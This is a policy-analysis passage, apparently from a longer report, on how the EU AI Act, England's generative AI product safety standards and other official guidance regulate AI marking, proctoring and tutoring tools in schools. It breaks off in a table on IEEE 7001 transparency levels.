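| Level of education | A placement tool that recommends a beginner or an advanced class | A tool that helps pupils choose next year's courses for themselves |
| Monitoring of tests | Software that looks for cheating during an exam | A plagiarism check on homework; cameras that look for bullying in corridors |

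An educational tool whose purpose isn't on the list is not high-risk under point 3, however much harm it could do, unless the Commission adds that purpose.

The European Commission interprets "institution" broadly, to include public and private bodies, online and in person, from early childhood to adult education. But an app that a pupil picks for herself is generally not covered, unless it leads to a certificate that public authorities recognise.

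The adaptive maths program from the previous section is ordinary learning software when it picks the next fractions exercise. If the company also intends schools to use its estimates to put pupils into maths sets, the program is assessing their level of education and becomes high-risk.

### Marks that count

The European Commission's draft classifies systems that evaluate learning by whether the assessment is summative or formative. A system is high-risk only if it contributes to a summative result, such as a final grade or an intermediate grade that counts towards one. The draft does not treat adaptive software, tutoring systems or tools that track pupils' progress as high-risk as long as they only support learning.

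The Commission's narrow reading has a sensible basis, since a pupil can recover from one badly chosen exercise, and a spelling app would hardly justify the testing and paperwork that an exam marker needs. But point 3(b) of the Act expressly includes evaluations that schools use to steer the learning process, and adaptive software uses evaluations this way, so a court could well read the point more broadly. The narrow reading also gives too little weight to slow effects, because a pupil who spends months on work that is too easy will know less when she sits the exam that counts.

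### A teacher's approval doesn't change the class

According to the European Commission, an AI grading system doesn't avoid high-risk status because a teacher approves every mark. Human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose, so a provider can't exempt it "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Article 14 requires oversight because a system is high-risk, so if adding oversight removed that status, it would also remove the requirement.

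Under the GDPR, by contrast, a mark can fall outside Article 22 if a teacher genuinely reviews it. The AI Act's approach fits the evidence on oversight better. In the Greek experiment, a teacher's approval did not guarantee a fair mark, so it is a poor reason to set weaker requirements for the software.

### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A system with a listed use can still escape high-risk status if it has no real influence on the decision. It has to fit at least one of four exceptions:

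- **A narrow procedural task**, such as sorting applications by year group, or averaging marks that a teacher has already given.
- **Improving finished human work**, such as checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions**, such as flagging that a usually generous teacher has marked one group harshly, so that a person can look again.
- **Preparation for an assessment**, such as translating or indexing the documents in an application.

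The European Commission reads these exemptions narrowly. It considers scoring or ranking people's work to be more than a procedural task, and recommending a particular result to be more than a preparatory one. Splitting a product into modules doesn't exempt it either. If one module rates an essay on five criteria and another adds up the ratings, the Commission treats the two as a single marking system.

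None of the exceptions apply to a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating their characteristics or behaviour. Predicting which pupils will struggle is profiling, but grouping them by age isn't necessarily. The draft gives the example of software that assigns children to schools using home addresses, siblings and parental status. This counts as profiling, so the software is high-risk even if its task looks administrative.

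Under this rule, profiling makes a system high-risk only if the system has one of the listed uses. A listed system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exceptions. The Commission expects many listed systems in education to profile people, so the exceptions will mostly apply to tools that handle documents, exam papers or past decisions.

The provider decides whether an exception applies, even though it has the most to gain from one. Before putting the system on the market, it must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database that a school can check before buying. A regulator can overrule the provider, and can fine it for misclassifying a system to get around the rules.

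### An essay-feedback tool and an exam marker

An essay-feedback tool that comments on a pupil's draft is not high-risk, because it supports learning and no grade depends on its output. If the company also intends teachers to use its suggested marks in a term grade, the tool is high-risk. The 12 out of 20 in the running example could be either kind of use, depending on whether the mark counts toward a grade.

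A feedback tool can also become high-risk if teachers use its output for grading. The European Commission describes a learning assistant that gives pupils continuous feedback and writes a report at the end of each unit. Teachers use the reports to help decide final grades, so the assistant is high-risk even though much of its work is formative. A provider that wants to avoid this classification should tell schools plainly not to use the output for grading, though leaving marks out of the product would be more convincing.

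An AI system that marks exams is high-risk, whether it issues marks itself or proposes them to a teacher. None of the exceptions applies, because a mark is an evaluation of the pupil's work.

The same probably goes for an AI that acts as a blind second marker. It produces a new assessment, which the draft doesn't allow under the exceptions for improving finished work or detecting patterns. A program that only compares ticked boxes with an answer key may fall outside the Act, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, and a fixed answer key leaves little to infer.

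### Eye-tracking during a test

Software that tracks a candidate's gaze in a graded exam and flags repeated looks away from the screen is high-risk, because it monitors the candidate and detects possible cheating. This applies whether the software works live or on a recording. The European Commission limits "tests" to those that lead to an evaluation or grade, so the same software in an ungraded practice session would fall outside this entry.

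Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions, such as stress or nervousness, in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A system covered by one of these exceptions may be legal but still high-risk. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

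An alert that reads "looked away 14 times" describes behaviour, while "appears anxious" infers an emotion. A provider should remove the second alert from the product, because the software would still be making the inference if invigilators were told to ignore it. A tool that guesses a pupil's mood from the wording of her messages may fall outside the rules on emotion recognition, because the European Commission counts facial expressions, posture and typing rhythm as biometric data but not the words a person types.

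One of the draft's examples, on exam monitoring, fits the draft's own rules badly. An invigilator who suspects a student of cheating in an online test asks an AI system for a second opinion. The system analyses her keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that her behaviour is consistent with cheating. The Commission exempts this use as an improvement to finished human work. But a suspicion is hardly finished work, and judging someone's behaviour from her personal data closely resembles profiling. A company would be unwise to build a product around this example before the final version confirms it.

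### An early-warning system

Systems that predict which pupils will drop out are probably not high-risk, but this case is the least certain because the draft doesn't mention them. Suppose a system uses attendance and grades to estimate that a pupil has a 60% risk of dropping out, and prompts her teacher to talk to her. It profiles her, but it doesn't decide her admission, grade or level of education, and it doesn't monitor a test. The nearest example in the draft is software that tracks pupils' engagement and gives teachers insights, and the European Commission doesn't classify it as high-risk.

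The answer changes if the company intends schools to use the risk score to move pupils to a lower track or into a special programme. The system would then help decide their level of education or assign them to a programme, and no exception would apply because it profiles them.

Teachers who see "likely to drop out" beside a pupil's name may expect less of her for years without ever making a formal decision about her. Annex III is tied to formal decisions, so it doesn't cover this kind of harm, and she wouldn't have the right to an explanation under Article 86 either.

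### A teacher who grades with a general chatbot

If a teacher asks a general-purpose chatbot to mark exam answers and the marks will count towards final grades, the use is high-risk. Either the chatbot company or the school should therefore have a provider's duties. Which one has them depends first on how the company presents its product.

If the company describes the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. The chatbot is then a high-risk system, the company is its provider, and the school is an ordinary deployer. Forbidding grading in the terms of service won't exempt the company if its advertising shows teachers marking exams. This reading could make many general chatbots high-risk, and companies have good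 reason to contest it.

If the company really does exclude grading throughout its materials, Article 25 comes into play. Under that Article, a deployer or anyone else takes on a provider's duties by doing any of the following:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifying such a system in a way that leaves it high-risk;
- changing the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

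A group of schools that puts its own brand on a marking tool could meet the first condition, although a contract can assign the duties differently. The teacher's exam marking looks like a change of purpose. Her school would then have to provide the testing, technical documentation and built-in oversight that the Act requires of a software company. It would be very unlikely to manage this, especially as Article 25 doesn't oblige a company to hand over documentation if the company has clearly said that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

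It is unclear whether a teacher "changes" a system's purpose just by using it against the company's instructions. It is also unclear who counts as the deployer. The school probably does if it approved the practice, but this is less certain if the teacher used a private account against school rules. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. In the meantime, a school should not use general chatbots for marks that count unless the company accepts a provider's duties in writing. Using a chatbot to draft comments on ungraded homework doesn't raise this problem, though data protection law still applies.

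### The new start date

High-risk duties for these uses should have begun on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force only six days earlier and moved the start to 2 December 2027. The dates that matter most to schools are now:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on emotion recognition in education, and other bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Notices and labels under Article 50 |
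| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for generative systems that were on the market before August 2026; a ban on systems that make intimate images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities, even if their design hasn't changed |

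Legal 500 points out that the December 2027 date is fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready, and advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

The postponement also enlarges the group of older systems that are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. A company could launch a marking tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to private schools without meeting the duties. Regulators are to judge changes by type and model, so a new sale apparently won't end the exemption. The exemption may not last long if a supplier replaces the underlying language model and regulators count that as a significant change.

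### For and against the delay

The main argument for the delay is that companies didn't yet know how to comply. The European Commission's Q&A page *Scope and objectives* explains that technical standards are decisive for legal certainty, and that the bodies writing them had missed their deadline. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and without a standard, each company making exam-marking software would have to guess what a regulator would accept. Many national authorities weren't ready either. Starting on time could have produced a lot of paperwork of uncertain value and might have driven smaller suppliers out of schools.

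The consumer group BEUC criticised the deal for weakening key protections, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The sixteen-month delay covers the whole 2026–27 school year, so pupils who sit exams in summer 2027 will do so without the new duties in force. The delay also rewards companies that put off the work over competitors that paid to be ready by August 2026.

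The argument about missing standards is convincing for accuracy tests and technical documentation, but much weaker for some of the school's own duties. A school doesn't need a European standard to tell pupils that AI helps decide their marks, or to appoint a trained teacher with the authority to change those marks. Lawmakers could have let those duties start in 2026 and postponed the rest.

### What protects students until December 2027

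The bans already apply, including those on manipulative techniques and exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The new ban on systems that make intimate images covers the "nudification" apps that pupils can use against classmates. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that this ban can also cover general image tools if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

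Article 50 is less useful for marking. It requires a notice when people interact with an AI system, so a pupil who chats with an AI tutor must get one. If a teacher uploads a pupil's essay to a marking tool, the pupil doesn't interact with the tool, so Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell her about it. The duty to inform her comes with the high-risk rules, though data protection law already requires the school to tell families how it uses pupils' personal data.

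A pupil has the least protection when her teacher approves a wrong exam mark that an AI tool proposed. Until the high-risk rules start, the AI Act doesn't require the company to have tested the tool, or the school to explain the tool's part in the decision. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not help her unless a court applies the reasoning from the SCHUFA case. Otherwise, she depends on ordinary exam appeals and national law. Her school could protect her better now by buying the tool only if it comes with the documentation and oversight features set out in the Act.

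## What official guidance for schools and children asks for

Until the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, official guidance is often the only text that describes what a school's AI products should do. It also covers tools that the Act barely regulates, such as an AI tutor whose output never affects a grade. One of the two most detailed recent documents comes from England's education ministry, which writes mainly for suppliers and lists features the software should have. The other is the European Commission's guidance for teachers, which gives them questions to ask.

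### England's product safety standards

The Department for Education's first attempt, *Generative AI* (2025), came out in January 2025. It described outcomes, such as keeping harmful content away from pupils, and left suppliers to decide how to achieve them. The department then interviewed more experts, and over 1,000 pupils took part in discussions in their schools, according to the slides in its *Generative AI in Education* (2026).

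The current version, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), dates from 19 January 2026 and is far more specific. It has thirteen headings. Nine of them cover fairly familiar ground or apply to nearly every product:

| Heading | What the ministry expects |
|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Suppliers state the learners' age, any special needs the product serves, and the subject. They back up their claims with evidence and review the purpose when they add features. |
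| Educational use cases | Suppliers choose from a list that includes lesson content, marking, tutoring and administration. |
| Filtering | The product blocks harmful content throughout a conversation, in several languages, in images, despite misspellings, and on pupils' own phones. |
| Security | The product resists attempts to talk it out of its rules. Suppliers test each new version or model before release. |
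| Privacy | Pupils see a privacy notice they can understand, at regular intervals. Suppliers assess the data risks and don't train models on personal data without a lawful basis. |
| Intellectual property | Suppliers don't train models on pupils' or teachers' work without the copyright owner's permission, or a parent's if the owner is a child. |
| Design and testing | Suppliers test with a realistic range of users, including children if children will use the product. |
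| Governance | Suppliers assess risks, run a complaints procedure and make their AI safety policies available. |
| Manipulation | The product doesn't flatter, show unjustified confidence, use guilt or peer pressure, or steer users towards paid options. |

The other four are monitoring and reporting, cognitive development, emotional and social development, and mental health. They apply to products that pupils use themselves and contain most of the requirements for human oversight.

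The ministry also makes the supplier that deals with the school responsible for ensuring that the underlying language model meets the standards, including some that only the company that built the model can meet. A school therefore has one company to complain to, which is simpler than dealing with the chain of providers behind many products in the EU.

The declared use could also matter outside England. A supplier that selects "assessment and analytics", which the ministry describes as including automated marking, would find it hard to argue to an EU regulator that its product was not intended for marking.

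### Features that someone can test

"An adult should keep an eye on how pupils use AI" is a principle that almost any product could claim to meet. The Department for Education turns it, and several others like it, into things a product either does or doesn't do. The tests in the right-hand column are illustrations:

| Principle | Feature | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible adult finds out | The school has to enter the safeguarding lead's contact details, and the product confirms them before it activates. High-risk alerts go to that person. | Leave the field blank. Then fill it in, type an agreed test message and time the alert. |
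| Someone can trace what happened | The product records prompts and responses. | Follow a script and compare it with the log. |
| Pupils do their own thinking | Hints come first, and the full solution only after a genuine attempt. | Ask for the answer outright, then after typing nonsense, then after a real attempt. |
| Pupils don't use it for too long | A hard limit ends the session. A teacher can override it but has to record a reason. | Try to carry on from another device, then look for the reason in the log. |
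| Pupils remember that it is software | The product avoids "I think" and human-like names or avatars, except in short, clearly marked role-play. | Send several hundred prompts and search the replies. |

None of these tests requires the company's source code, and a teacher with a trial account could do most of them in an afternoon. The results would be better evidence than a brochure advertising "safe, human-centred AI", but they would still leave a fair amount undecided.

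### A named safeguarding lead

The designated safeguarding lead is the member of staff in charge of child protection. Under the standards, the lead is told about possible disclosures of harm and patterns suggesting that a pupil has become emotionally dependent on the product. The product should detect signs of distress, including mentions of self-harm, phrases such as "no one will help", sudden bursts of use at night and repeated refusals to end a session. It can respond to milder signs by pointing the pupil to suitable support, but it should alert the lead to serious ones.

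High-risk alerts must arrive "within an agreed timescale", but the ministry doesn't say how long that should be, so a supplier and a school could agree on three working days. If a pupil writes late on a Friday about hurting herself, a prompt email alert would pass the test in the table even if nobody read it until Monday. The contract should name a deputy and set out what happens out of hours.

The ministry also sets no minimum share of real cases that the product must catch and no maximum number of false alarms. Two suppliers could both claim to "detect distress" when one product catches nine cases in ten and the other catches three. An inspection that only checks whether the feature is present won't tell them apart.

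Monitoring pupils also conflicts with protecting their privacy. The product has to log conversations, report on every pupil's engagement and detect when a pupil talks about her feelings or family. It must also store as little as possible, restrict access to authorised staff and use the information for nothing else. The ministry's compromise is to show teachers how much personal or emotional material a pupil shares, but not what she wrote. This protects her, but a teacher who sees only "high" beside a name can't tell whether the pupil is grieving or just talkative. The safeguarding lead will sometimes need to read what she wrote.

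Suppliers that also sell in the EU should be careful about how they detect distress. The English guidance mentions emotional cues "in language or behaviour", but inferring them from typing rhythm or webcam video could breach the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in schools.

### What counts as a genuine attempt

An AI tutor should start with a hint or a partial step, ask the pupil what she has understood, and add detail gradually. If she wants to switch to a mode that gives full answers more readily, such as a research aid, the product must make the switch harder or ask a teacher. It should also report how often pupils try to have it think for them, for example by clicking a button that reveals the solution, pasting text into the answer box, or accepting a suggestion that fills in most of the answer.

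Suppose a tutor asks a pupil to add 1/3 and 1/4. If she replies "Just tell me", she hasn't made an attempt. If she replies "2/7", she certainly has, because she has made the common mistake of adding the tops and the bottoms. "5" could be a guess or a slip. A group of teachers could write a hundred first replies like these and agree on which are genuine attempts. They could then count how often the tutor gives in too early and how often it keeps giving hints to a pupil who has tried and is stuck. Suppliers should report both counts, because a tutor that never helps anyone would score perfectly on the first.

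The default ban on complete worked examples is more debatable. In experiments with algebra in the 1980s, John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that beginners could learn more efficiently by studying worked examples than by solving equivalent problems. The ministry allows exceptions "in specific cases", such as reviewing prior knowledge, but a first lesson on a new topic isn't obviously one of them. The adaptive maths program described earlier would probably have to stop showing complete worked examples by default, and it isn't clear that its pupils would learn more as a result.

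Pupils seem to have wanted something similar. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, connects the expectation to a "schools mode" that pupils proposed in the discussions. He suspects that many tools that schools use or are considering won't yet meet the new standards, partly because the underlying models tend to flatter and give quick answers.

### Time limits and a recorded reason

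When a pupil reaches the hard time limit, the session ends and stays closed until a teacher or administrator resets it. The Department for Education doesn't specify how long the limit should be, so five hours would technically comply. A short limit can also cause problems, because a pupil who reaches it while doing homework in the evening may find no teacher available to reopen the session.

Asking teachers to record a reason for an override is good design. With the 120 essays, having to justify each change discouraged corrections, but here the same small nuisance encourages the cautious choice. The log also gives the school something to review. If every entry reads "needed more time", either the limit is too short or teachers are overriding it without thinking.

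### No "I think"

A pupil sees a notice that she is using AI once, at login, but the ban on the AI describing itself in human terms applies to every reply. The ministry wants phrasing such as "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data". It rules out lines such as "You can trust me" or "No one else will understand", which could draw a pupil away from people who might help her.

A program can check this standard in seconds by searching for "I think", so it is the easiest standard to check and to satisfy superficially. For example, "Great to have you back, it wasn't the same without you" would pass because it doesn't contain "I". The ministry's broader clause against trying to cultivate personal relationships covers such cases, but only a person, or another model acting as a judge, can apply it.

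The University of Oxford and the ministry openly acknowledge the need for interpretation. In the university's *Call for Submissions*, they invite people to mock up imaginary products that meet a standard, fail it, or raise real doubts about what it means. This is a sensible way to find the gaps, although suppliers would have benefited from having the results before January.

### The mark of 12 in England

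The English standards do much less for the pupil whose essay got 12 out of 20. They don't require a marking tool to withhold its marks until a teacher confirms them, show the passages a mark is based on, or record the tool's mark alongside the teacher's. The logging standard is for products that pupils use, and its examples don't include assessment tools.

She gets some indirect protection. The supplier has to test the tool with a diverse range of users and give evidence for its claims. The standard on manipulation also covers products for teachers and forbids "absolute, or unjustified confidence". A tool arguably breaks that standard if it gives an essay a 12 without showing that its marks for the same essay range from 9 to 15.

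EU law has the opposite emphasis. It will impose strict requirements on AI that marks exams from December 2027, but relatively few on an AI tutor that only supports learning. A supplier that followed both texts would cover most of what a school needs, and a school in either place can write the other's requirements into its contract.

### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission's 2026 booklet for teachers lists twelve questions on human agency and oversight and ten on transparency, divided between teachers and schools. They fall roughly into three groups, according to who is in a position to answer:

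| Who can answer | Examples |
|---|---|
| The school, from its own arrangements | Who checks the AI's output? Do parents know about its role, and can they raise concerns or opt out where appropriate? Have teachers had training? |
| A teacher, by trying the product | Can I change what the tool proposes before a pupil uses it? Are its messages clear to me and my pupils? |
| The supplier or an independent tester | Why does one pupil get this activity and another not? Has anyone audited the tool's reliability in a setting like ours? |

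Only about six of the 22 depend mainly on what the supplier discloses or on outside testing. The rest are things a school should know about itself, and discussing them at a staff meeting would probably reveal gaps that staff hadn't noticed, such as having nobody responsible for checks.

These questions are weak because most can be answered yes or no, with no standard for what would justify a yes. The clearest example is "Can I detect if the AI has made a mistake?" Nearly every teacher will feel able to say yes, and the teachers in the Greek experiment, who corrected only about half of an obvious error, might have said yes too. A school would learn more by planting a few wrong marks and seeing whether teachers catch them than by asking the question.

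In one of the Commission's scenarios, English teachers try out a model that gives pupils comments on their essays within minutes. The first question the Commission suggests is whether the teacher can review and adjust the output before a pupil uses it. With a class of thirty, she almost certainly can't do that within minutes, so the school has to choose between slower feedback and feedback that nobody has checked.

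### When "no" should block a tool

The Commission's advice that a "no" need not rule a tool out is right for many questions. If teachers haven't had training, the school can train them. In the essay-feedback scenario, the school might accept unchecked comments on a first draft, tell pupils that no teacher has read them, and look at a sample of the comments each week.

The Commission's guidance is too lenient on some questions. Staff training can't make up for a tool that produces marks that count and that teachers can't override. Nor can it make up for software that flags possible learning difficulties but that nobody has tested on younger children or pupils with additional needs. The Commission doesn't separate these problems from fixable ones, so a school under pressure to adopt a tool could answer "no" to many of the questions, write "seek clarification" beside each, and go ahead. Schools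 should decide before the pilot which answers would stop them from going ahead.

The Commission warns that a school may find it unfeasible to give up a system once staff have built their routines around it, which is another reason to decide early. It recommends trying a tool with one group of learners first, judging it against criteria set in advance, and agreeing in writing with the provider on support and maintenance.

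Parts of the booklet are already out of date, though this does not affect its questions. The text dates from November 2025 and gives the old start date for the high-risk duties, 2 August 2026. A head teacher who relies on it may believe that the maker of her exam-marking tool already owes her documentation. The booklet also lists software that tracks pupils' progress as a high-risk use, but the Commission's later draft guidelines exclude such software if it only supports learning.

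### UNESCO and the Council of Europe

UNESCO's *Guidance for generative AI in education and research* (2023) is mainly for governments. It proposes a minimum age of 13 for independent conversations with generative AI and divides duties among regulators, providers, institutions and individual users. This improves on the agency's 2021 Recommendation, which assigned most duties to all parties together. For example, providers should label generated content and explain their models. Institutions should monitor the tools' algorithms and data as far as they can, though a primary school using a commercial chatbot can do little of this.

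UNESCO's *AI competency framework for teachers* (2024) addresses oversight by setting out what teachers need to learn to exercise it. It lists fifteen competencies at three levels, beginning with an understanding that people should keep control of decisions. Such training is useful to teachers who have the time and the controls to act on it, but it can't provide either.

The Council of Europe has moved towards binding law. *Artificial Intelligence and Education* (2022), a report for the Council by Holmes, Persson and colleagues, examined AI in education from the standpoint of human rights and democracy, and pointed to the lack of independent evidence for many products. In 2023, education ministers from the Council's member states supported work on a legal instrument specifically for education, separate from the general AI treaty that opened for signature the following year.

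### Texts written around the child

Guidance on children in general has to cover those who use AI without a teacher's oversight, such as a fifteen-year-old on her phone. UNICEF, the UN agency for children, therefore assigns most of the responsibility to governments and companies. The third version of its *Guidance on AI and children*, published in December 2025, sets out ten requirements, starting with regulation and oversight. On transparency, it asks for information that children and the adults who care for them can understand.

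The 5Rights Foundation, a British charity, published its *Children & AI Design Code* in 2025. Under the code, companies identify, assess and reduce risks to children at each stage of a system's life. It covers any system that affects children, even one made for adults. Companies have no legal obligation to follow the code, but one that did would produce a record of the risks it had considered and what it had done about them, which an outsider could inspect.

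### The United States

Federal guidance in the US is more limited, because states and local districts run schools. In July 2025, the Department of Education sent grant recipients a letter on using federal money for AI. The letter says AI in schools should be led by educators, ethical, accessible, transparent, explainable and protective of data. It also says parents in particular should be able to understand how the systems work and take part in decisions about adopting them.

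An earlier federal report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning* (2023), went further into oversight. Its first recommendation was to keep "humans in the loop." It compared good educational AI to an electric bicycle, whose rider steers and feels the extra power, rather than to a robot vacuum cleaner, which works on its own. The comparison is helpful, but neither text lists a feature that a district could test before buying.

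### The main texts side by side

| | Who oversees | What they must be able to do | What people should learn, and who | Force and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Education | Teachers, administrators, the safeguarding lead | Receive alerts, read usage reports, approve a change of mode, override time limits | Schools: purpose, intended users, evidence. Pupils: how the product uses their data, and why it blocked something | Guidance. Suppliers declare their own compliance; certification is under consultation |
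| European Commission | Teachers and school leaders | Check, change and override outputs | Schools: how the tool makes decisions. Pupils and parents: the AI's role | Non-binding. Schools question themselves and their suppliers |
| UNESCO, 2023 | Regulators, providers, institutions and users | Monitor tools and outputs, enforce age limits | Users: which content AI generated, and how models work | Non-binding. Governments decide what to adopt |
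| UNICEF, 2025 | Governments and companies | Check that systems respect children's rights | Children and carers: information they can understand | Non-binding. No outside check |
| US Department of Education, 2025 | Educators, with parents involved | Use their professional judgement | Parents: how the systems work | Guidance on grants. Existing privacy and civil rights law still applies |

The documents agree that adults should stay in charge and that children should understand the AI they are using. They differ most on who is responsible for ensuring this. Only the English text describes in detail what an overseer will see on screen.

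### How many schools have guidance

AI use in schools has grown faster than guidance on it. In the US surveys reported in RAND's *AI Use in Schools Is Quickly Increasing but Guidance Lags Behind* (2025), 54% of students and 53% of teachers of English, maths and science said they used AI for school. Only 45% of principals said their school or district had a policy or guidance on AI, and 35% of district leaders said they trained students to use it.

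Two years earlier, in 2023, a UNESCO survey of more than 450 schools and universities around the world found that fewer than one in ten had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI. The two surveys covered different institutions, so they don't measure a trend, but the share has probably risen.

The number of schools with an AI policy is also a limited measure of oversight, because a page that bans ChatGPT from coursework counts as a policy even if the school has never asked a supplier about errors. Nobody seems to have surveyed how many schools have asked suppliers the European Commission's questions, or how many have rejected a product after comparing it with the English standards. FE News' *Policymakers must give teachers a stronger voice on AI policy in schools* describes a Cambridge University Press & Assessment report on English language teachers around the world, many of whom were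 using AI without clear direction. These teachers were early adopters, so less enthusiastic colleagues may have had even less guidance.

### Who checks that products comply

In England, suppliers have so far mostly checked their own compliance with the standards. Nine days after the standards came out, Teachmate (2026), which says 2,300 schools use its platform, published a table showing how it meets each one. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had helped the ministry develop them. There is nothing improper in this, and a clause-by-clause table is more useful than a general claim of compliance, but it is the company's own account. Urquhart, in *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*, makes a similar claim for Oak National Academy, a public body that produces lesson materials.

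The government has relied on persuasion. Bailey (2026) said in *Primary Education*, a minister's written answer to Parliament in April, that the ministry "continues to encourage industry" to comply.

The best evidence on whether such claims hold up comes from the EDDS Institute, which audited ten widely used educational platforms in the UK between September and December 2025. Its auditors compared each company's documents with the system's behaviour and the technical evidence. Companies could usually show policies but seldom working controls. In multiple cases they couldn't produce a completed data protection assessment, evidence of security testing or proof of safeguarding controls. Rules for AI features were often incomplete or missing. Some products with impressive paperwork lacked safeguards in practice, and some technically solid ones had poor governance, so a school couldn't have judged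 the products by their paperwork.

These audits came before the January 2026 standards and used the institute's own framework, so they don't show how many products now comply. The evidence submitted to Parliament omits the companies' names and how many of the ten failed each check. The institute also recommends more independent auditing, which is its own business. Even so, the finding is plausible, because writing a policy takes much less work than building a control.

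On 10 November 2026, England's Department for Education opened a consultation on an ed tech certification scheme that it would run itself. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that taking part could become a legal requirement if too few suppliers volunteer. The plans cover AI tutors, platforms for pupils with special needs and the systems that hold school records, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). The non-profit Digital Promise already offers voluntary certification for AI products used in US schools, based on criteria that it developed with school staff, district leaders and researchers (*A New Certification to Empower Informed AI Product Procurement*, 2025).

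The EDDS Institute complains that existing certification schemes rely heavily on documents from the companies they certify. England's scheme could avoid this because so many of its standards describe visible behaviour. An assessor who opens a pupil account and tries to get past the time limit will learn something she couldn't learn from a form. She should repeat the test after each major update, since a new underlying model can suddenly change how an AI tutor responds.

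### Can teachers verify what only suppliers know?

The EDDS Institute objects that official guidance makes schools responsible for systems they cannot examine. The European Commission, for instance, asks whether a school can confirm that all its AI tools comply with the GDPR, the AI Act and national data protection law. Even a large company's lawyers might hesitate to confirm that. The Department for Education's *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025) tells staff always to follow the product safety standards, although most of them describe how to build software. A teacher can choose a product that meets the standards if she can find out which products do, but she can't make the software resist jailbreaking, as the standards require.

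The Commission's partial answer is that educators don't necessarily need to understand how a tool works, as long as they can ask relevant questions of the provider or the public body responsible. Asking has some value, because a supplier that hears the same question about second-language pupils from fifty schools has a commercial reason to run the test, and a refusal to answer is informative. But a school that is told "Yes, we test for bias" learns little, and the audits suggest that it shouldn't take the reply on trust.

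Having each school check the product separately is also wasteful. If each of Teachmate's 2,300 schools spent five hours on it, that would take 11,500 hours in total, or about seven years of one person's full-time work, and most of them would be looking at the same documents. One competent team could do a much better job in a few weeks and publish the result.

The objection is therefore right about bias tests, security, data handling and the reasons behind a tool's output. Suppliers should have to produce that evidence, and a certifier or central purchasing body should check it once for all schools. But the objection is wrong about much of the rest, because only the school knows whether its safeguarding lead reads alerts at weekends, whether a tutor's hints suit the way its teachers explain fractions, and how long the person who approves the marks has to do it. A certificate can't cover these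 matters, and a school that buys a certified product may be tempted to stop checking them.

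## What technical standards specify

An assessor who certifies an AI tutor needs exact requirements to check it against. Under England's government guidance, products should send high-risk safeguarding alerts "within an agreed timescale", which gives the assessor no specific time to measure against. A technical standard might define "high-risk alert", list 200 test messages, and require the product to send an alert within five minutes for at least 190 of them. Two laboratories running that test separately should get much the same result.

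Definitions matter because the wording of a law can be imprecise. Teodorescu and colleagues criticize the AI Act for using "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. A supplier and a school could therefore sign a contract for "explainability" and expect different products. If a standard states a test for the term, they can use it to settle the dispute, and outsiders can use it to disprove a company's false claim of conformity.

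An exact threshold isn't necessarily a good one. A product that passes with 190 out of 200 messages has missed ten, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

### How a standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards bodies. For the AI Act, the European Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk systems. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists logging, transparency and human oversight among the subjects.

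When the committee finishes a text, the Commission assesses it and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Standards that go through this process are called harmonised standards, and the citation creates the presumption of conformity. The presumption covers only the parts of the Act that the standard covers, so a marking tool that meets a logging standard is not presumed to meet the oversight requirements. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then withdraw the citation. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission confirmed that it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act.

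Only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can produce harmonised standards. The engineers' association IEEE is not one of them, so following its transparency standard, IEEE 7001, brings no presumption of conformity. But IEEE 7001 is finished, applies to chatbots as well as robots, and defines levels of transparency, while most texts only require it.

### Five groups and five levels

IEEE (2021) offers the standard free of charge through its GET Program. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the reasoning behind the standard. It describes the draft, so details of the levels below may differ in the final version.

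The standards define transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form meaningful to that stakeholder. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

The draft names five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. A level describes a property of the product, and the assessor decides whether that property is demonstrably present. The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed product of the time would already have, and deliberately put the higher levels beyond normal practice. For robots, the levels for two of the groups are roughly these:

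| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the situation before and during the accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive simulation | A time-stamped log of inputs, commands and outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The log follows a recognised standard and includes high-level decisions |
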